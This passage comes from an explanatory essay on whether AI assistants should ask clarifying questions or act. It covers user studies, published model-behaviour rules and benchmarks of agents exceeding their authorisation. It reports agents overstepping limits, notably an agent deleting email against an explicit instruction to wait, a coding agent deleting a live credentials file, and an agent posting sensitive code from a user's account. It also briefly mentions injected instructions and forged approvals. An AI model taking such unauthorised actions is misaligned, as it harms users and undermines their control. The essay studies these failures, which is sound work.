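Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant based its reply on their answers. The other half got an immediate reply based on randomly chosen preferences.

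Two of the three replies broke a requirement shown on the participant's screen. In one case, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. If the user chose to install it themselves, the faulty reply recommended doing so with a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
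|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17% of the people who answered the model's questions agreed that the questions took extra effort. However, people who had answered questions spent less time on the reply and missed more faulty replies than those who had not. They were also less likely to describe the mistake in writing (30% compared with 38%), though this difference was not significant.

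People accepted 60% of replies that broke a requirement on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the requirement concerned another topic. They seem to have treated a topic as settled once the assistant had asked about it, even though its question had been about a preference and the mistake was about something else.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because people who had answered questions got replies that suited them better and asked for fewer changes based on taste. Zheng and colleagues didn't try to separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a more personal reply. The times in the table also exclude the time spent answering questions, so they don't show whether asking saved time overall.

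Li and colleagues had warned that a model's questions might lead users to put too much weight on its predictions, but they didn't test it. The new result complicates the choice between asking first and accepting correction later, because asking can make the user worse at correcting. The mailbox example gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose one job in ten contains a mistake that has nothing to do with Ruth's answer and lowers the value of the work by 12 if she misses it. If asking makes her 13 percentage points less likely to catch it, the expected loss is

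0.1 × 0.13 × 12 ≈ 0.16

When a wrong act was worth −2, asking first was worth 9 and acting at once was worth 6.4, so asking was still clearly better. That would change only if such mistakes were common or very harmful. An assistant that sends email for Ruth could reduce the risk by rechecking its work on the topics it has asked her about, as Zheng and colleagues suggest.

### What paid participants can show

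The studies differ in ways that affect how far their results apply to somebody like Ruth:

| Study | What the user had in mind | When the questions ended | Comparison without model-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Their own tastes and beliefs | After five minutes | Yes |
| M R and colleagues | A photograph on the screen | When the user stopped, or after fifteen | Only the user's first request |
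| Sayres and colleagues | Their own health problem | When the user stopped, after at least three minutes | An ordinary assistant that rarely asked |
| Zheng and colleagues | Set requirements and their own preferences | After two questions | Yes |

A photograph makes measurement easy because it stays the same while the user answers. Any detail the assistant recovers is a real improvement, and the questions can't change what the user is trying to get. But this also means the experiment can't show how well questions work when users have only a vague idea of what they want. Participants who can look up every answer will also seem better at answering than most users are.

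Li and colleagues studied opinions that people had to put into words for the first time, and the answers were messier. A participant who excludes .edu addresses and then accepts one has unintentionally given the model false information. But the later judgement, made by the same person a few minutes afterwards, may not be final either. Neither study checked a week later whether participants still agreed with their answers.

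Pay affects the measurement of patience even more. M R and colleagues offered a bonus for a close match and paid only people who completed the session. Participants' first requests had a median length of 74 words, much longer than Ruth's request about her mailbox. In Tang and colleagues' planning sessions, the median reply was 15 characters. People trying to earn a bonus by describing a picture well will put up with longer questions than people who want to finish a job.

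Even with the bonus, people in the image study answered a median of three questions per round, out of up to fifteen available. They may have stopped because they were tired of the questions or because they thought the assistant knew enough, and M R and colleagues suspect the second. If that is right, developers can let an assistant keep asking as long as its questions are good, but if people stop because they are tired, the assistant has to ask the most important question first.

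## Assistants in use: published rules, user corrections and failures

Ruth can tell her assistant how often she wants to hear from it. If she doesn't, it follows the habits its developer trained into it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, though OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models didn't yet fully match its description. Conversation logs, tests of agents and reports of accidents better show what assistants actually do.

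### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) favours guessing in ordinary conversation. Under its rules, a model that can't tell what a user wants should give an answer that holds up under several readings, or "a safe guess", stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. It should avoid trivial questions and assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

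When something looks like a mistake, the model should be more inclined to check with the user before doing anything with serious consequences. For example, a user may have left out a "not", or pasted in an article without noticing that its last line tells the model to search her email and forward what it finds.

OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that agents have to fill in more details themselves while keeping control of side effects. For long jobs, the 2025 rules require an agreed scope covering the goals the assistant may pursue, the time, money and access it may use, and the points at which it must pause. Every scope also has a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one.

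Within the scope, the assistant should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. She had clearly asked for deletion, so the reply seeks confirmation more than clarification, and some users would find it fussy. But seeing the list also lets her keep any newsletter she never opens but still wants.

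OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now need to understand people's intentions and values because they meet situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the approach much the same. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover several readings if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with the user when it expects them to regret a request, such as one to send an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made.

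In a change that directly affects agents, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which users can override explicitly. If Ruth writes "delete whatever you like and don't bother me", the assistant now has more reason to take her at her word. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports Claude Opus's opinion that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

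Anthropic puts more weight on pausing. In *Trustworthy agents*, it distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. During training, Anthropic places Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. The company also warns that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct it wants from Claude, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. This leaves Claude to judge how unclear a request has to be before it asks.

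Both companies describe something like a value-of-information calculation without the numbers, in which the model asks when the answer matters and a mistake would be hard to undo. Both conditions are hard to estimate, especially in long tasks. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, even though only some of its own staff were using it. The persistence that helps such a model solve hard problems also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access and, before restoring it, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole runs, and gave users more visibility and control.

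### What users do after a wrong guess

If assistants mostly guess, users have to do the correcting, and some of this shows up in conversation logs. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for it in a public collection of a million conversations with 25 chatbots. One of the researchers read the first 300 that went beyond a single exchange and kept 223 after removing offensive ones and those not in English. In 77 of them, about a third, the user commented on a reply or tried again. These conversations contained 101 cases of feedback:

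| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something the reply should have included | 24 |
| Pointed out a mistake and gave a correction | 18 |
| Pointed out a mistake without a correction | 13 |
| Thanked or praised the model | 9 |

The categories involve some judgement. A second person read part of the sample, and the two readers agreed fairly well on where there was feedback. They gave the same label to 79% of the cases they both found.

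Rephrasing is the most common kind of feedback, but it is only indirect evidence that a model misunderstood the task. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to sort her mail by client and then rephrases the request. The assistant may have used the wrong rule, but it may also have used the right rule carelessly, refused, or done exactly what she said and made her realise she wanted something else. The 18 corrections, such as "No, I wanted...", are more direct evidence of misunderstanding, although some could concern errors of fact.

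Misunderstandings can also go unnoticed in the logs. Someone who gets a useless answer and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who got what she needed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out conversations with only one exchange, which can't contain feedback on a reply, and about 334,000 of the million conversations remained. They had a language model search these, and it found feedback in 34.5%, almost exactly the share in the sample read by hand. This match doesn't show that the model was accurate. On the conversations that a person had also labelled, it found 58 of the 101 real cases and wrongly flagged 76 others, so its misses and false alarms partly cancelled out.

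In an older collection of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, other researchers had marked 48 errors but only 11 cases of user feedback. Even if every comment concerned a different error, more than three-quarters of the errors drew no comment. In the first mailbox example, acting before asking was better only if Ruth caught more than 87% of the wrong acts. She has more reason to correct her own mail than people had to correct a chatbot in 2019. Some of those people may also have noticed errors without mentioning them, but an assistant can't learn from errors that go unmentioned.

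Researchers can only find out how often requests leave something out by comparing them with what users turned out to need. Liu and colleagues did this and found gaps in over half of the coding sessions they analysed. Their finding is better evidence of task ambiguity than any count of rephrasings, though coding sessions may not resemble other uses.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also get the task right and still do something its user never allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case much like Ruth's. Emily asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. They were unimportant, so the only harm is that she trusts the agent less.

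Researchers from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina collected 44 documented cases of overstepping from news reports, online forums and other sources. They expanded these into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. The agent can always finish the job without any of those actions, but nothing prevents it from taking them. A simulated user replies only if the agent gets in touch.

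Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent harnesses (programs that give a model tools and run it step by step), for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked the record of each run for the unauthorised actions. A person reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 97.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% compared with 19.3%). Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from situations that had already led agents astray, so the rate for ordinary errands could be much lower. Their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them is therefore too strong. However, the count misses any oversteps that weren't on the lists.

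Only part of the 19.2% concerns unclear authority. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure on the agent came from malicious text, such as a forged approval. The other 168 include some tasks with vague instructions, ambiguous phrases or conflicting permissions, and others where the limits were clear enough but the permitted route took more steps, or where a tempting item sat next to the ones the user had mentioned. Zhang and colleagues don't give separate rates for these causes. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they did find that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%), so defences against attackers would leave much of the problem in place.

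Careful readers can disagree about what a request authorizes. In one case, a user asks an AI agent to send her performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sends the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person checking the verdicts thought this went beyond the request, while Claude Opus 5.5 treated the extra details as harmless context. Asking the user would have settled it, though many users would prefer an occasional extra detail to a question.

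Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest, and the difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, effort and subject. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the oversteps, because agents chose when to ask, and the simulated user had a fixed wish and reliably refused anything unauthorised. A real user might have changed her mind or let the agent go ahead.

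Of the 1,315 runs in which an agent overstepped, there were only 99, or about 8%, in which the agent asked a question before its first unauthorised action. In another 214, the agent asked only afterwards, when Emily's messages, for example, would already be in the archive.

Anthropic's published rules put more emphasis on pausing than OpenAI's do, but the two companies' models asked almost equally often in this test. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 43.2%, compared with 8.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These counts include requests for approval as well as clarifying questions, and the test used a simulated office, so rates in daily use may differ.

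Agents don't always need to ask the user what they are authorised to do, because a company may have written it down. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents on business tasks find out what they may do. In more than 99% of runs, the agent looked something up before acting, but often not enough. When the action was unauthorised, agents did harm before they had sufficient evidence in 32.8% of runs, compared with 7.2% for GPT-6 Astra. When the four strongest set-ups gathered enough evidence first, they decided correctly in 97 to 100% of unauthorised cases. This suggests that strong models often fail by acting too soon rather than by misreading the rules, though the runs with enough evidence may also have been easier.

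### Was the instruction unclear?

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her email. As SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting messages, and she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

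Her instruction was clear, but the agent didn't follow it. The workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the system seems to have dropped the rule about waiting when it compressed the material to fit the model's limited working memory. The agent later wrote to her that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause.

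The agent would have learned nothing new from a clarifying question, because Yue had already said what she wanted. Asking for confirmation would have saved the messages, but she had ordered the agent to ask and it didn't. The remedy has to be something that still works when the agent loses an instruction, such as a trained habit of checking before any deletion or a control outside the model.

Yue's agent had succeeded in weeks of trials, but her real inbox was a harder task than her test. Even when the task is identical, one successful run is weaker evidence about the next than a user might hope. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with each combination of model, effort and harness. Agents finished the job within their authority all three times in only 63.6% of these sets, compared with 75.7% of single runs.

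Another failure began with a vaguer request. SmarterArticles describes a paper by Yubin Qu of Griffith University and colleagues on coding agents that do more than users ask. In its main example, Claude Code is asked to clean up and deletes every file it finds, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The request was ambiguous in scope because it didn't specify which files were unwanted. Claude Code could have prevented the loss by asking whether to delete the credentials file, or by moving the files to a holding folder. It could also have guessed better, since almost nobody who asks for a clean-up wants to lose the credentials for a working system.

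The case for asking first is stronger in an example from AuthorizationBench. A user asks an agent to diagnose an error in some code and allows it to consult a forum, but doesn't mention posting. The agent posts a reply from the user's account that includes sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. Some users would be happy for an agent to ask strangers for help in their name and others would be horrified, so the agent couldn't know without asking. Either way, it should have had the common sense to leave the sensitive code out of the post.

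### Tighter instructions and narrower permissions

Some people would conclude from these cases that users should instead write more precise instructions and give agents less power. An agent asks a question only if it notices a problem, but limits on its permissions work even when it doesn't. If Yue's agent had been able to read her mail but not delete it, her messages would have been safe even if it forgot all her instructions. Permissions also take none of the user's attention once they are in place.

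Technical barriers would probably have prevented many of the oversteps in AuthorizationBench, where the researchers deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible. The 19.2% figure describes how agents behave without such barriers, so a company that restricts its agents properly should see less damage.

Precise wording helps less. It would have helped with the clean-up and the forum, but Yue's instruction was already precise. Users also have trouble noticing what they have left out. Stating every requirement takes time and can make models less reliable.

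Permissions are usually coarser than what the user wants. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which participants supervise an agent through a scripted day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 are necessary for the day's goals and seven go beyond them. Spending money, sending information and deleting things each include both kinds. A user who forbids all sending will therefore block messages she needs, while allowing it will let unwanted ones through. Access to private data is the only category that is always unnecessary, so banning it blocks nothing the user needs.

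An agent can instead ask for approval each time, but users may then start approving requests without checking them. OpenAI gives this as a reason not to define an agent's scope too narrowly.

Permissions also can't choose between two tasks that need the same powers. Ruth's assistant has to move messages whether she means clients or deadlines, so no setting will tell it which rule to use. What a restriction can do is make a wrong guess less serious, and so make some questions unnecessary. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of its reading. As before, the right act is worth 10, and asking first is worth 9. If a wrong act could delete mail for good and is worth −100, acting at once is worth

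0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

and the assistant should ask. If Ruth takes away its power to delete, so that the worst it can do is misfile a message, worth −2, acting is worth

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−2) = 9.4

and it can get on with the job. At 70%, it should still ask.

The assistant can also help write the tighter instruction. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything. The assistant first sends back a short plan with non-stop flights, three nights, a budget of $4,000 and all bookings within 24 hours. The user had mentioned neither a budget nor non-stop flights. Correcting a draft is much easier for her than thinking of every condition herself, and her approval also limits what the assistant may spend. But if she approves the plan out of habit, without reading it, she will have authorized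 the assistant to spend $4,000 without meaning to.
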